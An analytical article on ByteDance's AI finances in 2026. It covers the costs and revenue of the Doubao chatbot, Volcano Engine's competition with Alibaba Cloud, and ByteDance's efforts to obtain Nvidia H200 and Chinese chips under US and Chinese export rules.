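More than 200 million people used Doubao every day in the first half of 2026, and the app brought in less than 1 million yuan a day, according to LatePost. That is less than 0.005 yuan per user. LatePost estimated that running the app cost tens of millions of yuan a day by May, based on Volcano Engine's public prices, the models' profit margin and people's usage habits. The estimate excludes the data centres that ByteDance built for training.

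Other estimates vary widely. 虎嗅网 estimates that computing costs 130–240 million yuan a day, but that figure covers all 180 trillion tokens. Yicai cites an estimate by the research firm Xsignal that inference for Doubao's tokens costs about 8 billion yuan a year, or 22 million a day, with chips costing tens of billions more. Even at the lowest of these estimates, the app's income covers less than a twentieth of the cost.

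ByteDance launched Doubao subscriptions on 24 June at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month, with a student price of 38 yuan for up to six months. The cheapest plan gives at least five times the free allowance for office tasks and other demanding features. Ordinary chat, search and writing stay free, so the subscriptions are for people who use Doubao for work.

虎嗅网's *豆包收费，别掉进Grok的坑里* (2026) calculated that if 1% of monthly users paid, ByteDance would get nearly 3 billion yuan a year. According to 钛媒体, Morgan Stanley estimated between $101 million and $1.5 billion a year if 0.3% to 3% of users paid. The top of that range is about 27 million yuan a day, so even a very successful launch might only just cover the cost of running the app. A month after the launch, ByteDance had not disclosed the number of subscribers or the income, and 虎嗅网 reported that the company wasn't treating the paying share as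 a main target for 2026.

Advertising pays for ByteDance's other free apps but doesn't suit a chatbot. Yicai points out that people ask an assistant to finish a task, and an advert in the middle of the answer disrupts that. Shopping hasn't done much better. Doubao generated only about 10 million yuan of sales a day, on which ByteDance earns a commission. LatePost's explanation is that people shop partly because they enjoy browsing, so they don't want an assistant to do it for them. That seems more plausible for clothes than for printer ink.

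In June, ByteDance also tested taxi booking in Doubao with the ride-hailing company Cao Cao in Beijing and Hangzhou. DoNews's *豆包学会了打车，却还没学会挣钱* (2026) cites a reporter's test in which the same trip cost more through Doubao than through Cao Cao's own app, possibly because discount vouchers didn't carry over.

Businesses pay more readily. By November, Doubao Work's business customers were paying at a rate of 2 billion yuan a year (about 5.5 million a day), more than five times the whole chatbot's daily revenue in June. Tencent's WorkBuddy earned even more, with annualised revenue above $500 million, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026).

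Seedance may be the only big earner so far. LatePost reported in June that its revenue was running at $2 billion a year, with 70% left after server and inference costs, though growth had slowed. A week later Tan said that all the circulating figures for Seedance's revenue were wrong and too high, but did not give the correct one. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) still put ByteDance's total AI revenue at $4 billion in November, so Seedance accounts for half of it if LatePost was right. LatePost also reports that ByteDance began moving AI resources from consumer products to business ones after one of its senior executives visited Anthropic in the spring.

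### Other reasons to buy chips

User demand could absorb the December budget. If the daily total keeps growing by 20 trillion tokens a month and reaches 300 trillion by the end of 2026, the extra 250 trillion since December 2025 would need about 580,000 chips on the calculation's basic assumptions. At $20,000 each, they would cost $11.6 billion, or 78 billion yuan, almost all of the 85 billion yuan that the plan set aside for processors. But if the model has 10 billion active parameters instead of 30 billion, the cost falls to 26 billion yuan. The estimate is therefore too rough to show that demand does explain the budget.

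Token use grew more than tenfold in the year to June 2026, yet the 160 billion yuan budget planned in December 2025 was only about 7% above the 150 billion yuan ByteDance reportedly spent on AI infrastructure that year. ByteDance must have been getting many more tokens out of each yuan, or it already had chips to spare. By the basic calculation, the chips for 50 trillion tokens a day would cost about 16 billion yuan, about a tenth of the reported 2025 spending. Much of that spending must have gone on something other than answering users, unless the calculation's assumptions are far too generous.

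Training is a likely use of the computing power. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that ByteDance was training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, more than three times the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) gives a figure of 5 trillion.

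Training takes about 6 operations per active parameter for each token of training data. If the larger model has 300 billion active parameters and learns from 50 trillion tokens (both guesses), the final run would occupy about 39,000 H200-class chips for three months. At the developers Epoch AI studied, final runs used less than a quarter of research computing. If the same is true at ByteDance, and all the work fell in the same three months, the company would need more than 150,000 chips. That's fewer than the 417,000 needed to answer users, but training could easily take a large share of the budget, because it needs the best chips, placed close together, and ByteDance trains several kinds of model.

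Recommendation systems explain the size of ByteDance's spending better than they explain its growth. ByteDance's apps reached 1.26 billion people in China in September 2026, only 5.2% more than a year earlier, according to QuestMobile's figures in 凤凰网. Serving an audience that grows this slowly doesn't take twice as many chips, unless ByteDance is also moving to much larger recommendation models. ByteDance may be doing this, but it hasn't published figures that would show it.

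ByteDance could also be buying chips early in case it can't get them later. Its reported readiness to spend far more if H200s became freely available partly supports this, since its users' needs don't depend on American export rules. But the budget rose in May without that access, so a stockpile of H200s in China can't explain the increase. There were also signs of shortage in mid-2026. LatePost reported that Doubao would use more computing if ByteDance could get more Nvidia chips and Chinese inference chips, and one subscriber told 钛媒体 that the free version stalled at busy times. If ByteDance had a large stock of idle chips, it could have used them to fix this, provided they were installed and suitable for inference.

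## Volcano Engine's contest with Alibaba Cloud

Volcano Engine sells computing power and AI models to other businesses, so it earns money from the same kind of servers that ByteDance buys for its own apps. Its main rival is Alibaba Cloud, which has been in the business much longer and has far more revenue. On 29 October 2026 both companies announced that they led the Chinese market in selling access to AI models, and both were right because they counted different things.

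### What customers pay for

Some customers simply rent chips, storage and networking and run their own software on them. Volcano Engine entered cloud computing around 2020, years after its rivals. It found its opening in 2022, when the start-ups MiniMax and Z.ai began training models on its chips, according to 晚点's *火山引擎重心全面转向商业化，MaaS 上半年毛利率超 55%* (2026). (晚点 is LatePost's Chinese name.)

Other customers send requests to a model on Volcano Engine's servers and pay for each token it reads or writes, an arrangement called model-as-a-service (MaaS). They can choose ByteDance's models or outside ones such as DeepSeek's. Volcano Engine makes a gross profit on DeepSeek's models too, since it runs them without having paid to develop them.

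Volcano Engine also sells tools for building agents. HiAgent, launched in 2024, lets companies develop and run their own agents, and ArkClaw, from early 2026, is a more secure version of the agent software OpenClaw. Cheng explains in *How ByteDance’s Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China’s MaaS market* that a company's agent needs logins, permissions, memory and a record of what it did. Setting all that up on one cloud gives a customer a reason to stay, whereas customers who only buy tokens can switch by changing a few lines of code.

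Volcano Engine's sales help to pay for ByteDance's own computing. The fees cover the servers that customers use and leave some profit, and ByteDance can spread its engineering costs over more machines. Tan Dai, Volcano Engine's president, has pointed out that a one-percentage-point improvement in utilisation is worth 100 times as much on a million servers as on 10,000. Business customers may also use chips that would otherwise stand idle, but if all the chips are busy, ByteDance has to buy more for each new customer.

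Model services have so far brought in little compared with ByteDance's capital budget for the year, which was raised to more than 200 billion yuan. 晚点 reported that they earned 4.8 billion yuan (about $720 million) in revenue in the first half of 2026, with a gross margin above 55%. That leaves at least 2.6 billion yuan after direct costs, which presumably include the servers. The 4.8 billion excludes rented computing and possibly overseas sales. Tan told the Chinese news site 36Kr that overseas sales made up almost half of the business of Seedance, the video generator. KrASIA published the interview in English as *Volcano Engine bets better models not lower prices will decide the MaaS*.

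ByteDance also seems to use most of the computing itself. The market research firm IDC counted 2,858 trillion tokens on China's public clouds in the first half of 2026 (*中国MaaS市场实现近9倍增长*, reprinted by 电子产品世界, 2026). That is about 16 trillion a day across all providers, while Doubao models processed more than 120 trillion a day in March. Even if Volcano Engine had handled every token IDC counted, its cloud customers would account for only about 13% of Doubao's traffic. If it handled half, its approximate market share in 2025, they would account for less than 7%. Their share was probably 8–9% in mid-2025, since IDC counted only about 3 trillion tokens a day in the first half of that year. ByteDance's own use has apparently grown at least as fast as its customers'.

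### The push of January 2026

Eleanor Olcott of the Financial Times reported in January 2026 that ByteDance was hiring more cloud salespeople and cutting prices to challenge Alibaba. Her sources were staff, clients and competitors, according to The Cryptonomist's retelling, *Volcano Engine drives ByteDance cloud expansion in China’s AI infrastructure race* (2026). ByteDance's staff and clients apparently described the same campaign as its competitors, who have a reason to complain about discounts.

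The salespeople were offering companies custom AI assistants built with HiAgent. ByteDance had less of a track record in selling to businesses than in consumer apps. Its office app, Lark, had never brought in much revenue, according to a repost of the story on MEXC.

Volcano Engine had used low prices before. According to KrASIA's *Who leads China's AI cloud race?*, it cut the price of its Doubao Pro-32K model by 99.3% in May 2024, to 0.8 yuan per million tokens, and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu quickly followed. Cheng argues that Volcano Engine could sustain low prices because of its scale. For instance, it uses separate groups of chips to read requests and to write answers, because the two jobs make different demands on a chip. This saves money only if there is enough traffic to keep both groups busy. The company also gave its sales staff several times as much credit for selling model services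 as for ordinary cloud services of the same value.

The January campaign came just before the Spring Festival Gala, state broadcaster CCTV's Lunar New Year variety show, which Volcano Engine supported in 2026. The gala has one of the world's largest television audiences, so supporting it is both good publicity for a cloud company that few people outside the industry know and a hard test of its servers.

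Volcano Engine began the year with a target of more than 10 billion yuan in revenue from model services and had raised it by March, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026), citing LatePost. The next reported target was 15 billion. Tan confirmed in June that the target had gone up but wouldn't give the amount, and LatePost reported in October that the company had raised it beyond 15 billion. Even 15 billion would require 10.2 billion in the second half, more than twice first-half revenue. At a 55% margin, 15 billion yuan in revenue would yield a gross profit of about 8.3 billion for the year, or 4% of a 200 billion yuan capital budget.

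By the summer the company was talking much less about cheap tokens. Tan told 36Kr that models had been cheap in 2024 because they weren't worth more, and that better ones could sell for more. From the middle of the year, Volcano Engine used revenue instead of token use as its main measure of success.

### How both companies can be first

In September 2025 the two companies advertised their rival claims on airport billboards. The table shows the main counts for that year.

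| Period | Who counted, and what | Volcano Engine | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | IDC, tokens on public clouds | 49% | 27% |
| First half of 2025 | IDC, AI cloud revenue | 13% | 23% |
| First half of 2025 | Omdia, AI cloud revenue | – | 35.8% |
| All of 2025 | IDC, tokens on public clouds | 49.5% | 28% |
| All of 2025 | Omdia, AI cloud revenue | – | 38.1% |
| All of 2025 | Frost & Sullivan, AI cloud revenue | 13.4% | 40.1% |

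The first row comes from Yicai Global (2025) and the second from Olcott. Alibaba Cloud published both Omdia figures itself in July 2026. The Frost & Sullivan shares come from IT168's *沙利文全栈AI云服务报告：阿里云占比40.1%，超第二至第四名总和* (2026), which ranks Volcano Engine third, behind Baidu. For the same six months, IDC ranked Volcano Engine first by tokens and Alibaba ahead by revenue.

Most of the difference comes from what counts as AI cloud. Omdia counts model services and rented AI computing, and Frost & Sullivan also includes software platforms. Model services earned only about 1.1 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, according to 钛媒体's *火山和阿里MaaS“双第一”的虚与实*, while Omdia put the whole AI cloud market at 56.7 billion for the full year. A company could therefore handle half the country's tokens and still have a small share of AI cloud revenue.

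Low token prices explain less of Volcano Engine's lead over Alibaba than one might expect. Volcano Engine had 37.5% of model-service revenue in the first half of 2025 and Alibaba had 21%, according to AIX财经's *一份报告、两个第一，阿里云和火山引擎在争什么？* (2026). Both companies earned about 1.5 yuan per million tokens, calculated by dividing revenue by tokens and assuming that IDC's counts of the two cover the same services. The market average was 2 yuan.

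The 49.5% covers only businesses that call models on public clouds. It excludes ByteDance's own traffic from the Doubao chatbot, Douyin and Lark, so that traffic doesn't explain Volcano Engine's lead either. If IDC included it, the lead in tokens would be much larger, since Doubao's daily total in late 2025 was more than nine times the daily average for the whole market IDC counted that year, but the extra tokens would add nothing to Volcano Engine's sales.

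Omdia puts China's AI cloud market in 2025 at 56.7 billion yuan, Frost & Sullivan at 59.6 billion and IDC at 68.4 billion, according to 证券时报's *IDC：2025年中国AI云市场规模达到684亿元*. Alibaba's exact share is therefore uncertain, but all three firms put it ahead of Volcano Engine in AI cloud revenue.

### What a trillion tokens a day would earn

Customers who used a trillion tokens a day would use 365 trillion a year, so each yuan in the price per million tokens would add 365 million yuan to annual revenue.

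Volcano Engine charges 6 yuan per million input tokens for Doubao 2.1 Pro and 30 yuan per million output tokens. If nine tokens in ten are input, the average price is 8.4 yuan per million, and one trillion tokens a day would bring in about 3.1 billion yuan a year. If half of the input also qualifies for the 1.2 yuan rate for cached input, the average falls to 6.2 yuan and annual revenue to 2.3 billion.

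| Basis | Yuan per million tokens | Yuan a year from a trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao Pro-32K after the cut of May 2024 | 0.8 | 290 million |
| Average for Alibaba Cloud, and for Volcano Engine, first half of 2025 | About 1.5 | 560 million |
| Market average, first half of 2026 | 3.7 | 1.4 billion |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro, half of input reused | 6.2 | 2.3 billion |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro, no reuse | 8.4 | 3.1 billion |
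| Seedance 2.0, video from scratch | 46 | 16.8 billion |

The average market price is well below that of Doubao 2.1 Pro because many customers use lighter models or get discounts. The average rose by 86% in a year, even though price competition in text models continued. 钛媒体 attributes much of the rise to video. A 15-second clip from Seedance 2.0 takes about 309,000 tokens and costs around 14 yuan. Using Seedance's prices, 钛媒体 estimates that video generated about a third of the market's revenue from only 2.6% to 4.3% of its tokens.

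The last row of the table is not achievable for now because, by the same estimate, all of China's video models together used only 0.4 to 0.7 trillion tokens a day.

### Alibaba's reply

Alibaba was late to see selling tokens as a potentially big business. In February 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that charging for access to models brought in little. By March 2026 he expected model services to become Alibaba Cloud's biggest product, according to 晚点. In May management set a target of 30 billion yuan in annualised revenue from models and AI software by the end of the year, and by August that revenue had passed 16 billion yuan. Alibaba's target includes software subscriptions, so it isn't comparable with Volcano Engine's.

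Alibaba has also released new models quickly. Qwen3.7-Max, a flagship language model, came out in the first half of 2026, and Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, followed in November. Alibaba's Qwen app has far fewer users than Doubao but handles errands in more than 20 areas, such as shopping and travel, according to *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026). Alibaba is ahead in office assistants.

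Alibaba also designs its own AI chips, which could make it less dependent on Nvidia and perhaps lower its costs. It has built servers that link 128 of its Zhenwu M890 chips, and plans to mass-produce a successor, the V900, in the first quarter of 2027, too late to affect the contest in 2026.

The cloud figures are the most convincing part of the reply because Alibaba, as a listed company, has to publish them. Its AI cloud and computing division had revenue of 61 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026, up 53% from a year earlier, including 17.9 billion from AI-related products, according to 证券时报's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026). Those products brought in 9 billion in the March quarter, according to 产业家's *MaaS，到底给中国云厂商带来了什么？* (2026), so their revenue nearly doubled in six months despite ByteDance's price cuts.

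Alibaba has an advantage with companies that already keep their data on its cloud, because they can add a Qwen model without moving anything. Tan disputes that model services are inherently easier to leave than cloud services. He argues that customers could also leave cloud providers easily when those providers sold only servers, and that leaving became harder as the providers added products. He says that hardly any of Volcano Engine's 100 largest model customers from the end of 2025 have left. That is good evidence of loyalty so far, but it covers only about six months of a booming market.

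### The market in autumn 2026

IDC's latest figures, published in late October, show that model services brought in 10.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, almost ten times as much as a year earlier. Volcano Engine had 45.1% of that revenue and Alibaba 25.2%. In language models alone, Alibaba had 46.6%, Z.ai 10.6% and Volcano Engine 10.2%, according to 华尔街见闻's *IDC：阿里云占中国大语言模型MaaS市场份额46.6%，位居第一*. Volcano Engine and Alibaba announced their respective first-place rankings on the same day.

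IDC doesn't break down each company's revenue by type of model, but its published shares allow an estimate. Language models made up 47% of the market, or 5 billion yuan.

| First half of 2026, billion yuan | Volcano Engine | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Video, images, speech and other models | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| Total | 4.8 | 2.7 |

Nearly 90% of Volcano Engine's model revenue therefore came from something other than language models. Tan had said in June that Seedance alone accounted for more than half. The total matches 晚点's figure almost exactly, but this supports the total only if the two numbers did not both come from the company.

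In the wider AI cloud market, Alibaba increased its lead. Frost & Sullivan valued that market at 58.1 billion yuan for the half-year and put Alibaba's share at 42%, more than twice that of second-placed Volcano Engine, according to 金融界's *机构：阿里云占中国全栈AI云服务市场份额42%* (2026). That is about 24 billion yuan for Alibaba and at most about 12 billion for Volcano Engine. Volcano Engine still moved up from third place in 2025 by overtaking Baidu.

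The car industry shows the same division on a smaller scale. Alibaba had 45.1% of the 8.3 billion yuan that carmakers spent on public cloud infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Volcano Engine, which hadn't been among the top five infrastructure suppliers two years earlier, was second. Volcano Engine had 45% of the market for AI software inside the car, with Alibaba second, but that market was worth only 0.7 billion yuan, according to 象先志's *阿里云与火山重分汽车云* (2026).

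Volcano Engine and Alibaba Cloud are taking share from smaller rivals, and their combined share of model-service revenue rose from 58.5% to 70.3% in a year. Volcano Engine's position looks less secure than its 45% share suggests, because it depends so heavily on video. Kuaishou, which owns Douyin's main short-video rival, sells a competing video generator called Kling. Kling's revenue more than tripled to over 850 million yuan in the second quarter of 2026.

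Tan expects language models to be the bigger market in the long run and wants them to make up more of Volcano Engine's sales. That shift would further strain ByteDance's chip supply, because language models need scarcer chips than Seedance does, and the Doubao chatbot already competes for them.

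## Buying Nvidia chips for use in China

ByteDance's reported plan at the end of 2025 would have paid for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H200 chips. By early December 2026, it had received about 10,000 in mainland China, according to press reports. The US government had licensed many more, but Beijing kept most of them out, and in November Nvidia stopped shipping them.

### The 100 billion yuan plan

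On 31 December 2025, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2026, up from roughly 85 billion yuan in 2025. The plan depended on Nvidia being able to sell its H200 chip in China. Rajan covered the report for Reuters, which could not immediately verify it. In *ByteDance plans to spend about $14B on Nvidia's AI chips in 2026*, Chen, the original reporter, linked the plan to growing computing needs across ByteDance's apps, cloud business and language models.

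The 100 billion yuan for Nvidia chips was part of ByteDance's AI capital plan for 2026 and could still change, according to American Bazaar. That amount doesn't fit the Financial Times's account of the 160 billion yuan budget, which had 85 billion for AI processors of every make. The Financial Times's figures imply 75 billion for buildings, power and other equipment, but spending 100 billion on Nvidia chips would leave only 60 billion.

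The simplest explanation is that the two newspapers described different conditions. The plan reported by the Financial Times assumed that Nvidia's chips would stay hard to get. Spending 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips, on top of 75 billion for everything besides AI chips, would raise the budget to 175 billion, or more if ByteDance also bought Chinese chips.

The newspapers may also have counted different chips. The disputed 2025 budget reported by the Financial Times, with 40 billion yuan for chips in China and $6.8 billion for training abroad, comes to about 88 billion yuan. That is close to the 85 billion the South China Morning Post later reported for Nvidia chips that year, but the match may be a coincidence, since some of the 40 billion was probably for Chinese chips. If the 85 billion does include chips used abroad, ByteDance never meant to spend all of the 100 billion in China. A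 source may also have attached the 85 billion to the wrong year, since it was reported once for 2025 and once for 2026.

At the reported price of about $20,000 each, 100 billion yuan would buy around 714,000 H200s. The trial order of 20,000 would fill 2,500 standard eight-chip servers, enough to test the chip in ByteDance's own systems but far too few to run Doubao. When the Financial Times reported the order, Nvidia expected to start shipping H200s to China by mid-February 2026, according to TrendForce.

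### What an H200 can do

US export rules measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it uses. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The table uses the manufacturers' specifications. Huawei announced those for its Ascend 950DT in September 2025, before the chip went on sale.

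| Chip | TPP | Memory, gigabytes | Memory speed, gigabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 96 | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 128 | 3,200 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 141 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 256 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Up to 192 | 8,000 |

The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China after the United States introduced export controls in 2022 and then tightened them. The US government blocked even the H20 for a few months in 2025, and when it lifted the block, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip.

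The H200 has more than six times the H20's computing power but only 1.2 times its memory speed. The H20 is therefore reasonably good at writing answers, which depends mostly on memory speed, but much worse at training models and reading long documents.

Huawei's Ascend 910C comes closer to Nvidia's H200 in its specifications, though the H200 has about a third more computing power and 50% more memory speed. But engineers have spent years writing AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving a large training job to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Chinese alternatives have yet to match the H200's capabilities, which are particularly useful for training when combined with Nvidia's software, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story.

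### How the US licence works

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. His decision followed a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, turned the decision into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is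 just below the first limit, while Nvidia's B200 exceeds both.

The seller also has to meet several conditions:

- Exports to China must not delay any US customer's order, or take factory capacity away from chips for US customers.
- The total TPP of the chips exported to China may not exceed half of the total shipped to US customers since the product's launch. For a single model, that means one chip for China for every two in the United States.
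- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check every shipment there before export. It may test a sample instead of every chip.
- The buyer must keep the chips from military users, including those who would connect remotely, and must describe how it screens customers and secures the site.

The last condition is awkward for a cloud company. If Volcano Engine wanted to rent out H200s, the application would have to list the Chinese customers who would use them remotely. ByteDance could avoid much of this disclosure by using the chips only for its own models.

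The US government takes its share through a 25% tariff that isn't part of the rule. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new policy covers only exports from the United States. Applications to ship directly from another country still face a presumption of denial. Each chip therefore has to travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays the tariff and the laboratory tests the chip, and then on to China. If customs valued each chip at $20,000, the tariff on ByteDance's trial order would be $100 million.

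Companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,000, or about 26%. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence records behind these figures on 19 November, in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). To ship every approved chip within the 50% cap, Nvidia and AMD would need to have supplied at least 1.76 million of the same models to US customers.

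AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), also a Reuters story, lists approvals for Tencent (150,000), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000), but not for ByteDance. The Financial Times had reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent could each buy up to 100,000 H200s. That is well below the committee's number for Tencent, so the Financial Times figure for ByteDance may be wrong too.

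If that figure is roughly right, ByteDance's US clearance covered about $2 billion (14 billion yuan) of H200s, a seventh of the 100 billion yuan it reportedly planned to spend on Nvidia chips. So even if Beijing had approved every import, ByteDance couldn't have spent the full amount on H200s for China in 2026.

### What Beijing has let in

Beijing allowed no H200 imports at first. In May 2026, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, to buy the chip, but that none of them had received any.

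Officials softened their position in the summer, telling ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a July story in The Information relayed by AsiaOne. The total might be below 200,000, and the officials wanted companies to turn to Chinese processors first for inference. This division roughly matches the chips' strengths, since the H200's advantage over Chinese processors is greatest in training.

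On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). A month later, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the preceding weeks (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*).

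Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest of their chips outside the mainland to protect sales by Chinese chipmakers, but told them they could send H200s to Hong Kong. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but China runs it as a separate customs territory. A company with a US licence for China can therefore take delivery in Hong Kong without bringing the chips through mainland customs.

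Using the H200s in Hong Kong is harder because the city can't supply enough power, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. At up to 700 watts each, they would draw up to 420 megawatts, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers.

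On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China under licence. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, a figure also reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

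These sales are too small to account for the stockpile. At $20,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys 120,000 H200s, a fifth of the estimated 600,000 in Hong Kong. Kessler had also described the quantity shipped before mid-July as very small. Nvidia may not have counted some of the chips as sold yet, or traders may have brought them in by other routes. The estimate may also be too high.

In late November, Reuters was still reporting about 10,000 chips each for "several" big internet firms, and no newer count seems to have come out by early December. The table compares ByteDance's reported deliveries with its plans. It uses the December 2025 price and exchange rate, and the same assumptions as the earlier estimate that processing Doubao's 180 trillion daily tokens takes 417,000 chips.

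| ByteDance's H200s | Chips | Cost, billion yuan | Tokens a day they could process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received by August 2026 | About 10,000 | 1.4 | 4.3 trillion |
| Trial order | 20,000 | 2.8 | 8.6 trillion |
| Reported US clearance | Up to 100,000 | 14 | 43 trillion |
| What 100 billion yuan would buy | 714,000 | 100 | 308 trillion |

The chips that arrived cost less than 2% of the 85 billion yuan for processors. Based on the earlier guesses, the final run of the 10-trillion-parameter model that ByteDance is reportedly training would take about three months on 39,000 H200s, and almost a year on 10,000.

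ByteDance could have more Nvidia chips. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had also entered mainland China through intermediaries and indirect routes, though they did not say how many or who had them.

Nvidia chips are expensive on the unofficial market. By the end of October, a mainland seller was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with the banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. A Chinese university's procurement notice listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*. That is about three times the $20,000 in the Financial Times story. At the university's price, 100 billion yuan would buy about 229,000 chips.

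### The rush for graphics cards

Together with Alibaba and Tencent, ByteDance has also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore* describes the card as the most powerful Nvidia product the companies can legally obtain under US rules. That presumably means without a special licence, since the H200 is more powerful.

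Nvidia will not fill most of these orders. Chinese customers ordered more than 6 million cards in total, while Nvidia expects to make at most 3 million for the entire world in 2027, according to *传字节、阿里、腾讯订购超300万张英伟达GPU，总价逾350亿美元* (杨, 2026). Nvidia told its partners that it might fill only 5% to 10% of the orders. For the three companies, that would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion at the list price of about $11,400. Buyers expected only tens of thousands of cards by early 2027, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia*.

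ByteDance's share of the orders isn't public. If it was a third, ByteDance ordered nearly $12 billion of cards and can expect to pay for about $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion of them. An estimate of its 2026 spending based on its orders would therefore be far too high. Customers also have a reason to order more than they need when they expect a supplier to ration its products, so the 3 million figure probably overstates real demand.

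### The arguments over the sales

In Washington, supporters of the sales don't want American companies to lose the Chinese market. Huang, who resigned in November 2026, had argued in April that giving it up would do the United States a disservice, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The government also collects the tariff, and BIS says the conditions in its rule will keep China's computing capabilities from overtaking America's and protect supplies for US customers.

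Opponents of selling Nvidia chips to China want to deny Chinese AI developers the computing power, partly because it could help China's military. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". He was discussing a separate rule on remote access, in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

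They also doubt that BIS checked the buyers properly. The approvals for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD cover 272,000 chips, 31% of the total, and the Pentagon lists all four companies as firms it believes have links to China's military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called such a share astonishing. Kessler had pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The Commerce Department replied that its rule puts significant extra security requirements on applicants, and Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

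Much of the disagreement is about what ByteDance and its rivals would do without H200s. If they would buy Huawei's chips instead, a ban gives Huawei money to improve those chips and does little to slow Chinese AI. If Chinese factories can't make enough chips, each H200 adds to Chinese companies' computing power. The evidence from 2026 favours the second view for now. Even allowing for inflated orders, companies wouldn't pay three times last year's price for an H200 server if they could easily get good Chinese substitutes. That may change as Chinese production grows, and selling H200s now could slow that growth by taking some of Huawei's customers.

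Chinese internet companies need more computing power than they can get, and a shortage of H200s makes it harder for them to train models that compete with American ones. But Chinese officials seem to worry that those companies will depend on a supplier whose exports Washington controls, and that Chinese chipmakers will lose orders while they are catching up. Letting in small batches of H200s for training is a compromise.

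Nvidia's halt in November gave ByteDance more reason to be cautious. If ByteDance had built its 2026 plans around 714,000 H200s, it would have lost its supply within a year of Trump's decision, with no explanation from Nvidia.

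## Chinese chips and ByteDance's own designs

With so few H200s reaching the mainland, ByteDance is relying more on Chinese chips. When it raised its budget in May 2026, it gave these chips a larger share. According to Feng, it did so because Chinese tech companies want to reduce geopolitical risk and because Beijing has called on them to use more domestic semiconductors.

The size of the shift isn't public. As recently as February, ByteDance planned to spend more than half of its 160 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and its own chip project, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance turns to Samsung for custom AI chip production*, which summarises a Reuters story.

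### Orders from Chinese chipmakers

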